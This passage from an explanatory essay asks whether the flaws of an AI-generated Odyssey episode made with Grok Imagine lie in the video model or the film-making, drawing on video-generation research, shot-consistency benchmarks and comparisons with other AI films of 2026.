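Penelope loses something similar. In Homer, she tests Odysseus by pretending that someone has moved their bed, which he built himself and knows can't be moved, but in Nolan's film she simply runs to him. Glazebrook (2026), in *Allison Glazebrook discusses the portrayal of women in Christopher Nolan’s The Odyssey*, likewise found that the women lacked the sexual and intellectual complexity they have in the poem. These are stronger objections to the film's treatment of Homer than any in Musk's posts.

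Nolan's most historical idea is to connect the story with the Sea Peoples, raiders who attacked Egypt and other kingdoms in the early 12th century BCE. It is also one of his least Homeric ideas. The historian Tristan Hughes was impressed, because Egyptian records of the raiders include group names that may refer to Greeks. McDaniel cringed at every mention, since no ancient Greek text refers to the Sea Peoples. Shanks also objected to the history, saying the evidence for a general collapse of civilisation is much less clear than the film suggests.

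Still, Nolan keeps the poem's nonlinear order, an Odysseus whose stories the audience can't fully trust, and the duty of hospitality to strangers. His film contains far more of the *Odyssey* than the episode does so far, because the episode is set mostly before the poem begins. That leaves little of the episode to compare with the poem. Its apparent use of the Palamedes legend is no less faithful than Nolan's use of Sinon, since neither character appears in Homer.

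### What AI could make easier

Fidelity to the text is the easiest kind of accuracy to achieve, and AI could help by making a longer version affordable. McDaniel estimates that reciting the whole poem takes 16 to 18 hours, so any three-hour film has to cut most of it. A series could include everything in about 150 seven-minute episodes. Eighteen hours of raw footage would cost about $121,500 at 1080p, assuming the same clip prices and one-in-five success rate as for the 150-minute film. Conventional television could also cover the whole poem but would cost far more.

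AI also removes some practical reasons for inaccurate props, since a generated ship doesn't have to float and no actor has to wear bronze armour that covers his chin. But viewers still need to see the characters' faces. Nolan's helmets are more open than real ones so that viewers can recognise who is who, and the episode's critics already found its bearded men hard to tell apart.

These savings help only a film-maker who knows what to ask for. A director could give Grok Imagine pictures of the Dendra armour or a Mycenaean loom as references. Without them, the model fills in the details from its training material, which probably contains more Hollywood depictions of Greeks than archaeological drawings. The winning entry in xAI's $100,000 contest, which TechRadar described as a prize for a "historically accurate" *Odyssey*, had a Cyclops with three eyes. Homer's Cyclops has only one, so Odysseus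 can blind him by putting it out and then escape.

A film can match the objects of the Bronze Age or of the poet's own time fairly well, with or without AI, if its makers accept some conflict with the text. Following ancient artists is easier, because they disagreed with one another and updated the costumes. Even with a better video model, no film can meet all four standards, because Odysseus can't speak both Homeric and Bronze Age Greek in the same scene.

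## Does the fault lie in the video model or in the film-making?

Some critics judged the technology by the episode. According to the subheading of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, it reveals a "gap between generative video hype and cinematic reality", and according to Vargas's, it exposes "what AI filmmaking still can't fake". But a dull scene can have other causes. If Odysseus delivers a clumsy line with a stiff face, the video model is probably to blame for the face, but the writer is to blame for the line.

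### How a video model makes a clip

xAI does not appear to have published Grok Imagine's design. It disclosed nothing about the technology behind version 1.0, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Ethan He, who led work on Grok Imagine before leaving xAI, wouldn't describe the company's methods either when he appeared on a podcast in June 2026 (Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*). He did explain the standard process, using examples from Cosmos, a model he had worked on at the chip company Nvidia.

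One second of 720p video at 24 frames per second contains about 22 million pixels, too many for the main network to handle one by one, so engineers train a compressor. It might turn each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of 16 or 48 numbers. A colour patch normally takes 768 numbers, so the list is 16 to 48 times shorter. The compressor can also turn the lists back into pixels at the end.

**Removing noise.** During training, engineers add random noise to compressed clips and train the main network to remove it. Each clip comes with a detailed description, usually written by another AI model, because the titles people give their videos are little help. In He's example, a mountain scene was titled "I'm so happy today". To make a new clip, the model starts with pure noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt. In the scene with the toy horse, the early steps might settle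 roughly where Penelope and Odysseus stand, and the later ones the shape of her fingers. Different starting noise leads to a different clip, even with the same prompt.

The main network is usually a transformer, the type of network that chatbots use. Its attention layers calculate how much each piece of the clip should depend on every other piece. This is how Penelope's hand can look the same at the beginning and end of the clip, even if the horse hides it in between.

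Grok Imagine may work differently. xAI described Aurora, an image model it introduced in late 2024, as "autoregressive", according to Data Phoenix's *Grok just got a new image generator and a free usage tier*. An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence word by word. These models normally use attention too, so long videos would still take a lot of computation.

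### Why clips are short

If a clip has *n* pieces and attention links each piece to all the others, the model has to calculate about *n*² links. Doubling the length roughly quadruples this computation, so a 30-second clip needs about twice as much of it as two separate 15-second clips. Making the whole seven-minute episode in one run would take about 28 times as much attention computation as making it in 28 separate 15-second clips.

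Total computation grows less steeply than attention, because the other parts only double when the length doubles. Dalal, Koceja and colleagues estimated in *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) that a one-minute video with full attention would take 11 times as long to generate as 20 separate three-second clips. If attention were the only computation, it would take 20 times as long.

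To reduce computation, the researchers took a model that could make only three-second clips, limited its attention to one three-second segment at a time, and added layers that carry information across the whole minute. These layers contain a small neural network that keeps training while the model generates the video, so its changing settings store information about the other scenes. Generating a one-minute video this way took about 2.5 times as long as generating the segments separately.

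The researchers trained the system on about seven hours of *Tom and Jerry* cartoons from the 1940s, with a written description of every segment. They had it and three rival methods each make a one-minute cartoon for each of 100 new plots. When viewers compared the results blind, the new method scored 34 Elo points higher than the next best, which means winning about 55% of the time by the formula used in the video rankings.

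One of the losing methods changed the colour of the house and showed Jerry stealing the same pie twice. The repeated theft damages the story, though each clip might look fine on its own. The winning method made mistakes too. Boxes changed shape where two segments met, a piece of cheese hovered, and the kitchen suddenly became much brighter as Tom turned round.

The new method led because its videos moved more smoothly, looked better and were more consistent. It scored two points below one rival on following the written plot, which is practically a tie. So carrying more information across the minute made the cartoons look more coherent but didn't make them follow the story more closely.

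In March 2025, when Dalal and colleagues wrote, the longest clip from any public video tool was 20 seconds. Grok Imagine's limit is still shorter, at 15 seconds.

### Why faces and places change between clips

Thousands of different faces would fit the prompt "a bearded Greek king in a brown cloak". If the director makes two clips separately, each starts from new noise and the second doesn't depend on the first, so the king's face can change. Rooms change for the same reason. Dalal and colleagues suspected that their boxes changed for a similar reason, because the model settled on a different plausible box in each segment.

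A character's acting is harder to keep consistent than his face. Odysseus could show anger in many ways, from shouting to a cold stare, and a conversation makes little sense if he switches between them at every cut. An actor who has read the script knows how angry Odysseus should be by the fourth line, but a video model has only the prompt and any images, video or sound the director supplies with it.

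A director can supply reference images of Odysseus and his house with every prompt. By November, xAI's *Video Generation* also described a way to place up to four images at exact moments in a clip. These images help with faces, rooms and positions, but a portrait of Odysseus doesn't show what he has just learned or how he should react.

The reference picture also has to be good. *GroundShot* (2026) points out that if software generates a story's shots in order, it may take its reference picture of a character from a poor early shot, which weakens all the later ones. It proposes generating the shots in a different order, so that better reference pictures are available.

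Software can store parts of finished shots and supply them to the model when it makes the next one, but choosing which parts to supply is hard. According to *UnityShots* (2026), a system that relies only on much earlier shots drifts as the characters and settings change, while one that relies only on the latest shot loses the characters' original appearance. UnityShots therefore keeps material from both the opening shot and the end of the previous one.

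*CineMem* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on stories that return to an earlier place. The *Odyssey* often does this, most obviously with Odysseus' house. The system searches the earlier footage for the parts most relevant to the new shot, but the example videos last only 15 seconds.

*REEL* (2026) trains a separate program to choose the images used as memory. Compared with having no memory, this improved consistency between shots by 15.1% on one video model and by 20.7% on MiniMax H3, the open model that ranked third on Arena in December. The program doesn't need access to a video model's inner workings, so a studio could in principle adapt it for Grok Imagine. Memory can still fail over a long film, because details that identify a character may be diluted or overwritten, as *Memento* (2026) notes.

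A model can also generate several shots in one run, with attention linking all of them. This gives Odysseus a good chance of keeping the same face and mood through a conversation, but the computation needed rises steeply with each added shot, and one bad shot can mean regenerating the whole scene. Suppose each shot in a five-shot scene has an even chance of being usable. Making the shots separately takes ten attempts on average. If all five must come out right in the same run and their faults are independent, the scene takes 32 runs on average, or 160 shots. The real difference would probably be smaller, since a run that gets one shot right is more likely to get the others right too.

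### Tests of several shots in a row

Researchers have only recently begun to test video models on storytelling. As late as April 2026, *MuSS* (2026) argued that existing tests mostly judged single shots and did not adequately measure storytelling.

*PersonaShot* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video systems by giving them descriptions of 1,000 short sequences from real videos, many of them professionally edited, averaging 5.3 shots each. It scored the results from 0 to 1 on how well people, emotions and camera positions carried over from shot to shot. Seedance, made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, scored highest.

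| What *PersonaShot* measured | Seedance | The other eight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | 0.98 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Same person from shot to shot | 0.67 | 0.46–0.58 |
| Facial movement over time | 0.56 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Emotions that develop sensibly | 0.62 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Pace of cutting suits the story | 0.66 | 0.47–0.54 |
| Left and right stay consistent across cuts | 0.82 | 0.49–0.71 |

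The researchers set the scale for each measure separately, so 0.98 for picture quality and 0.56 for facial movement aren't strictly comparable. It is safer to compare systems on the same measure. ShotStream had the best picture quality, at 0.99, but came seventh overall, partly because its videos matched their descriptions poorly. Good pictures evidently don't guarantee that the shots will work together. ShotStream was built for speed, and in *ShotStream*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) used it to generate five-shot sequences at 16 frames per second on a single graphics chip, which works out at about 25 seconds per sequence.

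Software scored the videos, and it was least reliable on the measures that matter most for acting. When the researchers checked it against experts' ratings of 25 sequences, its pick of the better of two videos matched the experts' choice about 76% of the time on whether objects stayed in the right state, but only 65% of the time on facial movement, compared with 50% for guessing.

*CAST-Bench* (2026), which tests sound as well as pictures, compared Seedance 2.0 with two other leading models on videos of one to nine shots. All three models' scores fell most between one shot and two. Further shots made much less difference, and sometimes the score rose. This suggests that the first cut causes much of the decline, and that a film-maker who wants to avoid mistakes should cut less often, even if the total running time stays the same. The episode instead cut often, using very short shots.

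None of these tests included Grok Imagine. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the developer's own paper, says that Seedance "remains imperfect". If the best system in *PersonaShot* has trouble with faces and emotions across cuts, Grok Imagine very likely does too, but the tests don't show how much.

### Better planning against a better model

*StoryEngine* (Wang, Wang and Jin, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for judging how much of the fault lies in the video model and how much in the film-making, because the experiment varied the planning and the video model separately. The StoryEngine system keeps a written record of where everyone and everything is at the start and end of each shot. It has no apparent connection with the Wonder Studios software of the same name.

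In one of the paper's examples, a student leaves her backpack in a locker, goes back to a classroom for a notebook, and returns to the locker. A rival planning system put the backpack in the locker too early and never showed her storing it. For the *Odyssey* episode, a similar record would list Penelope as holding the toy horse before the farewell and Odysseus as holding it afterwards. If a clip set after the farewell mistakenly shows the horse still in her hands, the software tries to correct the clip rather than accept the mistake as a new fact.

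The researchers tested four methods on 60 stories of ten shots each, using either Google's Veo 3.1 or Wan2.2, a small open model. Each score is the average of seven measures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Veo 3.1 | Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot made independently | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| MovieAgent | 0.539 | 0.543 |
| ViMax | 0.627 | 0.607 |
| StoryEngine | 0.769 | 0.737 |

With Veo 3.1, changing the method raised the average by as much as 0.243, whereas changing the video model while keeping the method fixed made a difference of at most 0.032. At first sight, this strongly suggests that the film-making is at fault.

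These results warrant caution, though. The seven measures cover events, objects, places, faces and lighting, but not acting. All the methods used the same image model to make still pictures, which probably narrowed the gap between the two video models. The independent method was also bound to do badly on events because its prompts left them out. ViMax is a fairer comparison, and StoryEngine beat it by 0.142 with Veo.

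Planning didn't solve every problem in the experiment. No method scored above 0.67 for preserving lasting changes, such as a broken object staying broken. Similarity between pictures of each story's least consistent face rose only from 0.30 to 0.41 with Veo. The video model also mattered more for some tasks than the averages suggest. With ViMax, the score for showing the required events fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the researchers replaced Veo with the smaller model.

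StoryEngine's planning is closer to a continuity supervisor's work than a screenwriter's, because it can ensure that the right character is holding the toy horse but can't ensure that the audience cares about it.

### How many shots have to go right

A film needs many good shots in a row. At four seconds per shot, the episode would have about 105. Suppose that each has a 95% chance of containing no visible error, and that errors in different shots are independent. The chance that all 105 are clean is

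0.95^105 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

On average, about five shots would contain an error. For an even chance of an error-free episode, each shot would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time. A 150-minute film with 2,250 shots would need a per-shot success rate of 99.97% for the same chance.

This is why a model can produce impressive single clips and still leave visible mistakes in a seven-minute film. But the calculation assumes that the editor uses the first version of every shot. A sensible editor would choose between several takes, which quickly lowers the odds of a visible mistake.

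| Takes per shot | Chance of at least one clean take | Chance for all 105 shots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99% |

If the makers kept generating until each shot was clean, they would need about 111 clips on average. At five minutes of work per clip, that is a little over nine hours, compared with 44 hours in the earlier cost estimate, where only one clip in five was usable. Fixing errors that people can recognise therefore mostly takes labour and money, and a well-funded production has little excuse for leaving the obvious ones in.

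Software can do some of the selecting. *Video-T1* (2025) found that video quality consistently improved when a system used more computation to search among possible versions and score them. But xAI reported that its early partners did not find quality useful if generation was too slow or expensive for them to try again (*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*).

Extra takes help less with acting than with obvious visual errors. An editor can spot a six-fingered hand at a glance and discard the take, but a slightly lifeless look may only become obvious once the scene is complete. If a model handles close-ups of quiet grief badly, most of the takes will also be bad in the same way, so the assumption that takes are independent fails where the film most needs a good performance. Extra takes can't improve a clumsy line either, because every take contains it.

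### Sorting the complaints

The reviewers' main complaints fall roughly into these groups.

| Complaint | Likely cause | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lips out of step with speech | Mainly the model | More takes, or fewer close-ups of people talking |
| Stiff faces and odd movement | Mainly the model | More takes, but only if some are good |
| Robotic performances | Both | A better model, better lines and more careful selection |
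| Men who look alike | Both | Reference pictures with clearly different faces, hair and clothes |
| Changing accents | Both | One fixed voice per character, or actors |
| Confusing geography and abrupt cuts | Both | A wide shot to establish the place, and fewer cuts |
| Long narration and clumsy dialogue | Writing | Another draft |
| Only one named character | Writing | Using the others' names |
| No momentum | Mainly writing and editing | Fewer events and longer scenes |

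This sorting is based on what the tools could do, since the makers haven't described their process. If a chatbot wrote the script, AI would also be partly to blame for the clumsy dialogue, though the video model would not.

People who blame the model can argue that its limits shaped the script by giving the director good reason to rely on a narrator. *PersonaShot* strengthens this argument, because facial movement and emotional development are among the weakest results in its test. A writer who wants to show Odysseus hesitating between his lie and his child needs a face that changes gradually over several shots.

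This argument explains why the makers might have wanted a narrator, but not why the narration had to be dull. Film-makers can choose stories that suit a limited tool. Chris Marker's *La Jetée* (1962) consists almost entirely of still photographs with a narrator, so it has no lip movements, and many critics consider it a masterpiece. Pixar chose toys as the main characters of its first feature, *Toy Story* (1995), when computer animation tended to make everything look like plastic.

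The Odyssey has plenty of material that would suit the model. Viewers would accept an unnaturally still face on a ghost, and they have no real Cyclops to compare lip movements with. Walker and Wonder Studios, or whoever chose the scenes, instead began with bearded men talking, which exposed the model's weaknesses. They may have had no choice if xAI wanted realistic people to show off the product, but that would still be a decision about the film, not a technical limit.

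His view of the next few years also partly supports the people who blame the film-making. According to Latent Space, he expects progress to come from "video agents", systems that plan a video, generate it, evaluate the result and edit it. If he is right, much of the missing quality would come from better planning, evaluation and editing. But he expects software to do that work, so his view doesn't defend AI film-making as it is now. It suggests that current video models still need a person or other software to tell the story.

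The writing and editing are probably more to blame for the boredom, and the model for the unpleasant faces. Ha found some shots at sea convincing but was still bored, which a weak model doesn't easily explain. The makers could also have cut the narration, named the characters and rewritten the dialogue without any improvement in Grok Imagine. The complaint about performance is the hardest to assign, because a good performance depends on both the dialogue and the model's ability to generate expressive faces.

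### What a fair test would hold constant

The simplest test of the writing would be to film the episode's script with competent actors, keeping the same scenes, narration and running time. If viewers were still bored, the script or the editing would be at fault, but if they became interested in Odysseus, more of the blame would lie with the model. A radio recording with good actors would be cheaper, though it would test only the words.

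Testing the model would require making the film with several video models, keeping the script, director, reference pictures, voices, music, budget and working time the same. Giving each model the same number of takes instead would be less fair, because a fast, cheap model that gets one clip in five right may be more useful than a slow one that gets one in two. Testing the film-making would require several directors to each write and make a seven-minute version with the same model. xAI's contest in August came fairly close to this, since all entrants had to use Grok Imagine for scenes from the *Odyssey*, but xAI didn't control how much time or money they spent.

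A combined test would be better still, because the effect of the film-making may depend on the video model. In the simplest version, researchers could make four films from two scripts and two models. With a weak model, a subtle script might work no better than a crude one, because the faces can't show the subtlety. The same script might work much better than the crude one with a strong model. Someone who tested only the weak model would then wrongly conclude that writing hardly matters. A full test would need more scripts and several directors, so that one person's lucky or unlucky film didn't decide the result.

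The viewers shouldn't know which model or director made each film, or that Musk had anything to do with the project. They should have whole films to watch and be free to stop at any point. Researchers could then record when they stopped, whether they could retell the plot and tell the characters apart, and whether they wanted to see the next episode. Nobody seems to have run such a test with Grok Imagine.

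## Have other AI-generated films of 2026 told a story better?

Without a controlled test, the best comparison is with other AI-generated films from the same year. A few got better reviews than the episode, and some Chinese serials have drawn very large audiences. But none of the English-language works was a clear success with critics, and some have had only one proper review.

A few chosen cases can't prove what makes an AI film good or bad, because the makers, tools, subjects and critics all differ. But they can rule out some simple explanations. For example, if a series with professional actors still gets terrible reviews, professional actors aren't enough to guarantee good ones.

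### Two other AI versions of the Odyssey

A feature-length AI *Odyssey* already exists. Fountain 0, a London studio, announced *Odysseus: The Fall* on 14 July, a week before Musk made his promise. Ash Koosha wrote and directed the film, composed the music and used his own face for Odysseus. The photography site Fstoppers reported that it was 135 minutes long and took three months to make, on a budget in the mid five figures. Koosha worked on it part-time, and people performed the voices, according to The A.V. Club. The newsletter Generative AI Art reports that he made the pictures with the video model Kling and Google's image model Nanobanana.

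The teaser drew complaints about stilted dialogue and faces with no inner life, similar to those about the Grok episode. The Verge also gave a poor review to the finished film, which Fountain 0 planned to rent out on its own website for $9.99. gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026) summarises that review and describes the film as hard to watch because of both its quality and its length. The running time in the headline may be rounded, or Koosha may have lengthened the film after announcing it.

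One person made a feature in three months for perhaps a five-thousandth of Nolan's budget, so running time was not the main obstacle to Musk's promise. The film also comes close to the *Hell Grind* director's idea of one person making a whole film, but its reception is not encouraging. Koosha himself has said that "a tool has never made a film worth watching", and that every good film came from a person with something urgent to say.

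Devendra Tak's *Odyssey: Returning Home* runs nine minutes, closer to the episode's length. It leaves out the monsters and battles and is about what remains of Odysseus after the war and the voyage. The review site CineDump found its painterly pictures striking, if repetitive, and considered it more a meditation than a traditional film. Tak avoided much of what went wrong in the episode by not attempting that kind of story, so the review is little help in judging whether AI films can hold an audience with a plot.

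### Two features with kinder reviews

Koosha had done better with his previous film, *Dreams of Violets*, which premiered at the Tribeca Film Festival in June. He and his brother Pooya made it in two months for under $2,000, according to their press release on Morningstar. The 74-minute film follows several people in Iran during the recent anti-government protests. They include a boy in a wheelchair who sees the violence from his window and a surgeon whom the authorities confront while he is treating a protester. Koosha performed much of the dialogue and altered his voice with AI tools.

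TheWrap criticised *Dreams of Violets* for stiff movement, generic expressions, distracting cuts and muddy dialogue. Critics found nearly all of these faults in the Grok episode too. But TheWrap called *Dreams of Violets* one of the most thought-provoking films at the festival. It said the broken-up story could resemble a traumatic memory, though it also kept the film from the emotional depth it needed. It also saw a good reason for using AI, because film-makers in Iran can't openly show what the government does. Others were less forgiving, and The A.V. Club called the film "essentially an AI-generated snuff film."

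Koosha's two films are useful to compare because he directed both within a few months. *Dreams of Violets* is about half as long, moves between characters and concerns the country where he was born. *Odysseus: The Fall* has to keep viewers interested in one man for more than two hours. These differences may explain why the films were received differently, though the critics at TheWrap and The Verge may just have different tastes.

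Of these films, *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute action comedy from the start-up Higgsfield AI, received the clearest praise for its writing. A group of struggling East London rappers steal a boat for a music video and find it full of cash, which gets them into trouble with two crime cartels. Higgsfield made the film in four weeks for $2 million, half of which it spent on running AI models. The characters have the faces of celebrities who licensed their likenesses.

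Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) calls the writing the film's strongest suit and credits the human screenwriter. It criticizes the images, which sometimes look over-polished, and a character who seems hardly bothered by a violent beating. Semafor blames poor prompting for this, but a model that is bad at showing pain could produce the same result from a good prompt. The review is only a few paragraphs long and covers the dialogue more than whether the plot works.

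Two other films often mentioned in this discussion are harder to use as comparisons. Higgsfield has promoted *Hell Grind* as a Cannes film, but a statement quoted by Fortress of Solitude mentions only a presentation at an industry event in Cannes that third parties organised. The site's own comment that it looked like a tech demo was about the trailer.

The other is *Critterz*, an animated feature whose creator, Chad Nelson, works at OpenAI. TechRadar's *This new OpenAI-backed movie has a budget of just $30 million* reported a plan to make it in about nine months for $30 million, with human voice actors and original artwork. Digital Trends later reported that it was heading to Cannes, but there seem to be no reviews of a finished film.

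### Professional writers and actors on "On This Day… 1776"

*On This Day… 1776* did not do well despite having skilled people behind it, which suggests that a lack of them is not the main problem with AI films. Darren Aronofsky, who directed *Black Swan* and *The Wrestler*, made the series through his AI studio, Primordial Soup, with Time Studios. Each episode shows an event from the American Revolution, and Time releases it on YouTube on the event's 250th anniversary. The early episodes last less than five minutes.

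*Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (Orland, 2026) describes how the team worked. Two of Aronofsky's regular writing partners oversaw the scripts, and members of the American actors' union recorded the dialogue. People also composed the music, edited the episodes and mixed the sound. The team drew storyboards and collected pictures of the places and characters, and an AI model then generated the shots one at a time.

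Someone close to the production told Orland that each episode took weeks. The team might get what it wanted on the first take, the 12th or the 40th, so the assumption that one clip in five is usable may be too generous for difficult shots. The team preferred short shots because one mistake in a 20-second clip means regenerating the whole clip. It chose short episodes partly because characters and places are much harder to keep consistent over two hours.

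The reviews were harsh. Orland reports that CNET wrote of "AI slop" and the Guardian called the series "embarrassing". The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky's On This Day … 1776* gives the most detailed criticism. The voices don't match the mouths, the cutting is feverish, and few wide shots show where anyone is. The story also moves so fast that nearly every line has to explain something. Most of these criticisms also apply to the Grok episode, although it, unlike the series, doesn't use human voices.

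The Guardian also complained of "ChatGPT-sounding sloganeering" in a script that people had written. Critics evidently can't always tell who wrote a bad line, so the clumsy dialogue in the *Odyssey* episode is not good evidence that a chatbot wrote it.

These reviews all cover the first few episodes, from the beginning of the year. Orland's source expected later ones to improve as the tools did and the team gained experience, but it is unclear whether they have. Drop Media's *Time Studios and Darren Aronofsky use AI to tell the story* gives the first episode of Aronofsky's series 85,000 views after four days. The Grok episode had 7.6 million in about the same time, but YouTube and X count views differently, and Aronofsky didn't have Musk's X account to promote his series.

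The reports also differ on Google DeepMind's part in the series. Drop Media says the series used DeepMind's technology, while Orland says the company isn't involved. Both could be right if Primordial Soup used the tools without working with DeepMind's staff.

### A year's work on "Gods Don't Give Gifts"

Zack London, who makes popular science fiction videos under the name Gossip Goblin, took much longer over his first feature. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December. Generative AI produced every image, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), but human actors perform all the voices and people made the music. About 31 people worked on the film, and London says the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year. That would total about 97,000 hours if everyone had worked the whole year, which is unlikely. Koosha's three months of part-time work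 can't have come to more than a few hundred hours.

The film consists of four linked stories about a bleak future, including a fight to the death between a man and a mollusc. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that London expects most AI work to be "really bad", just as the music site SoundCloud has enabled some really bad music. Musk is one of London's fans.

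Townhall's *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (2026) reports that no critic had reviewed the film by 6 December, and instead quotes three comments from the review site Rotten Tomatoes. One commenter found the film boring and badly written. Another called it "deeply resonant" and praised the voice actors. A third, who loves AI content, thought it looked mostly beautiful but felt sleepy because the story was lacking. Anthony Ha had a similar opinion of the *Odyssey* episode. Nobody has checked whether any of the three commenters had seen the film.

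Much better evidence should come after 22 January 2027, when the film is due to open widely. Some large cinema chains have agreed to show it, so there will be proper reviews and ticket sales. The Academy's rules define animation as a human craft, so in November it ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar without judging its quality.

### Chinese AI serials

AI-generated video fiction has found its largest audience in China with micro-dramas, serials made for phones, usually in very short episodes. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* is about five modern soldiers who land in medieval China with rifles, a medical kit and little ammunition or fuel. A team of six makes the series, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker. It started on 22 August and by mid-November had 1,000 episodes of under two minutes each and more than four billion views, according to Xinhua's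 *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026).

Four billion views over 1,000 episodes is an average of four million per episode, lower than the Grok episode's 7.6 million, and anyone who watched the whole series would account for 1,000 of those views. But many people evidently returned for more episodes, and millions ordered future seasons in advance. That is better evidence of an interesting story than a high view count for one post.

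*Guixu* is closer in form to the *Odyssey* series. One person without any film training made its 12 science fiction episodes for 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Each episode is about eight minutes long, so the whole series is about as long as a feature film. Xinhua reports that it has had 100 million views, but doesn't explain how the platforms count them. Xinhua is also a state news agency, and China wants to promote this industry. There are no independent reviews of either series.

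ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026) quotes Oksana, a 26-year-old actor in China who has lost most of her work to AI dramas but is "obsessed" with them. She calls them "truly good" and falls asleep with the sound on. She also says she can't concentrate on anything else, so part of the appeal may be that the serials are hard to stop watching.

These hits are rare. Companies released about 490,000 micro-dramas in the first nine months of 2026, more than 90% of them made with AI, and one executive estimated that only about 0.5% became hits (People's Daily Online's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026)). That is still about 2,450 hits. It would be unfair to expect xAI's first attempt to match the best of so many releases.

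The 0.5% hit rate also doesn't show that AI drama is especially bad. There were already about 15 times as many new titles as in all of 2025, and viewing time hadn't grown to match, so the share of hits would probably have fallen even if quality had stayed the same. A fairer comparison would need the hit rate for live-action micro-dramas in the same months.

The Chinese results may also not apply to the people who saw the *Odyssey* on X. Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026) reports that Chinese companies still find it hard to win over audiences abroad, although AI is helping them expand there.

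### What goes with a better reception

The table leaves out Tak's short, and "unclear" means that the coverage doesn't settle the point.

| Work | Length | Published cost | Human script | Human voices | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Odyssey* episode | 7 minutes | None | Unclear | Unclear | Very poor reviews |
| *On This Day… 1776* | Episodes under 5 minutes | None | Yes | Yes | Very poor early reviews |
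| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 135 minutes or more | Mid five figures | Yes | Yes | Very poor |
| *Dreams of Violets* | 74 minutes | Under $2,000 | Unclear | Yes, altered with AI | Divided |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | 110 minutes | $2 million | Yes | Unclear | One mixed review, writing praised |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | Feature | None | Yes | Yes | Three mixed viewer comments |
| *Armed into the Song Dynasty* | 1,000 episodes under 2 minutes | None | Unclear | Unclear | Over 4 billion views |
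| *Guixu* | 12 episodes of about 8 minutes | About $30,000 | Unclear | Unclear | 100 million views |

Films with human voices don't reliably get good reviews. Koosha's *Odysseus* and *1776* both used human voices. In *1776*, they may even have made the flawed lip movements more obvious, since the actors' voices didn't fit the generated mouths. But critics also complained about the lips in the *Odyssey* episode, where the model may have generated the voices.

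**A strong script** looks more promising. *The Cully Hill Boys* had the best-liked writing and one of the kinder reviews. But *1776* shows that a script written by a person can still be weak. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because often the only evidence that a script is strong is that a reviewer liked it.

**Stylised pictures** may help, since viewers don't expect a painted face to move like a real one. CineDump liked the painterly look of Tak's short, and the most favourable of the three comments on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* praised its strange characters. The works with the worst reviews all tried to look realistic, but *Dreams of Violets* did too, and one kind review and one viewer's comment are weak evidence.

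**Short episodes** include both the greatest successes and some of the worst failures. They make mistakes easier to avoid, but they also tempt the makers to rush. *1776* and the Grok episode tried to fit a lot of history into a few minutes. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* has even shorter episodes, but anyone can grasp at once that the soldiers are stranded and will run out of bullets. Its makers can spread the consequences over hundreds of episodes, and they use viewers' reactions to improve later ones. Homer's story would suit this treatment quite well, because Odysseus also has a simple aim and meets one obstacle after another.

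Money doesn't explain much either. *Dreams of Violets* cost less than $30 per minute of running time and *The Cully Hill Boys* about $18,000. If "mid five figures" means $50,000, *Odysseus: The Fall* cost about $370 per minute, and it got worse reviews than either.

### Is the weakness general to AI film?

Nearly all AI films in late 2026 may have trouble telling a story, which would make the *Odyssey* episode typical. Aronofsky, Koosha and the Grok team drew the same complaints about faces, speech and pace, though they used different tools and had very different levels of experience. *1776* is the strongest evidence for this view because so many skilled people worked on it. IndieWire reporter Brian Welk reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample, the six hours of AI shorts he watched as a juror for the Reply AI Film Festival. He kept noticing the same dreamlike styles, and more technical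 novelty than storytelling. gen-ai.news' *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026) suggests that the dreamlike look may be a way to hide what the models do badly.

*Armed into the Song Dynasty* and *Guixu* are the strongest counterexamples to this reading. A series doesn't usually reach 1,000 episodes and sell future seasons unless viewers care what happens next. *The Cully Hill Boys* and, for some critics, *Dreams of Violets* are weaker counterexamples.

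The other reading is that some AI productions are worse than others, as with conventional films. Its supporters can point out that critics rarely review live-action epics made by one person with $50,000, and that such a film would probably be bad too. On this view, the *Odyssey* episode failed because its makers chose a rushed prologue full of bearded men and narration. The difference between Koosha's two films fits this reading, and so do the Chinese hits. The strongest evidence against it is *1776* and the fact that English-language critics did not clearly admire any AI drama in this group.

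Each reading seems right about a different part of the problem. Unconvincing faces and speech turn up in almost every realistic AI film that critics have described in detail, so the *Odyssey* makers would probably have had some trouble with them whatever they did. Boredom is a less common complaint. *Dreams of Violets*, made for under $2,000, had many of the same visual faults but still gave one critic something to think about.

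## Do viewers reject AI-made films whatever their quality?

Critics and viewers nearly always knew that AI had generated the films they were judging, so some of their hostility may have had little to do with the faces or the plot. If many people turn against a film when they learn that AI made it, even a much better second episode of the *Odyssey* would get a poor reception.

### Nolan on AI

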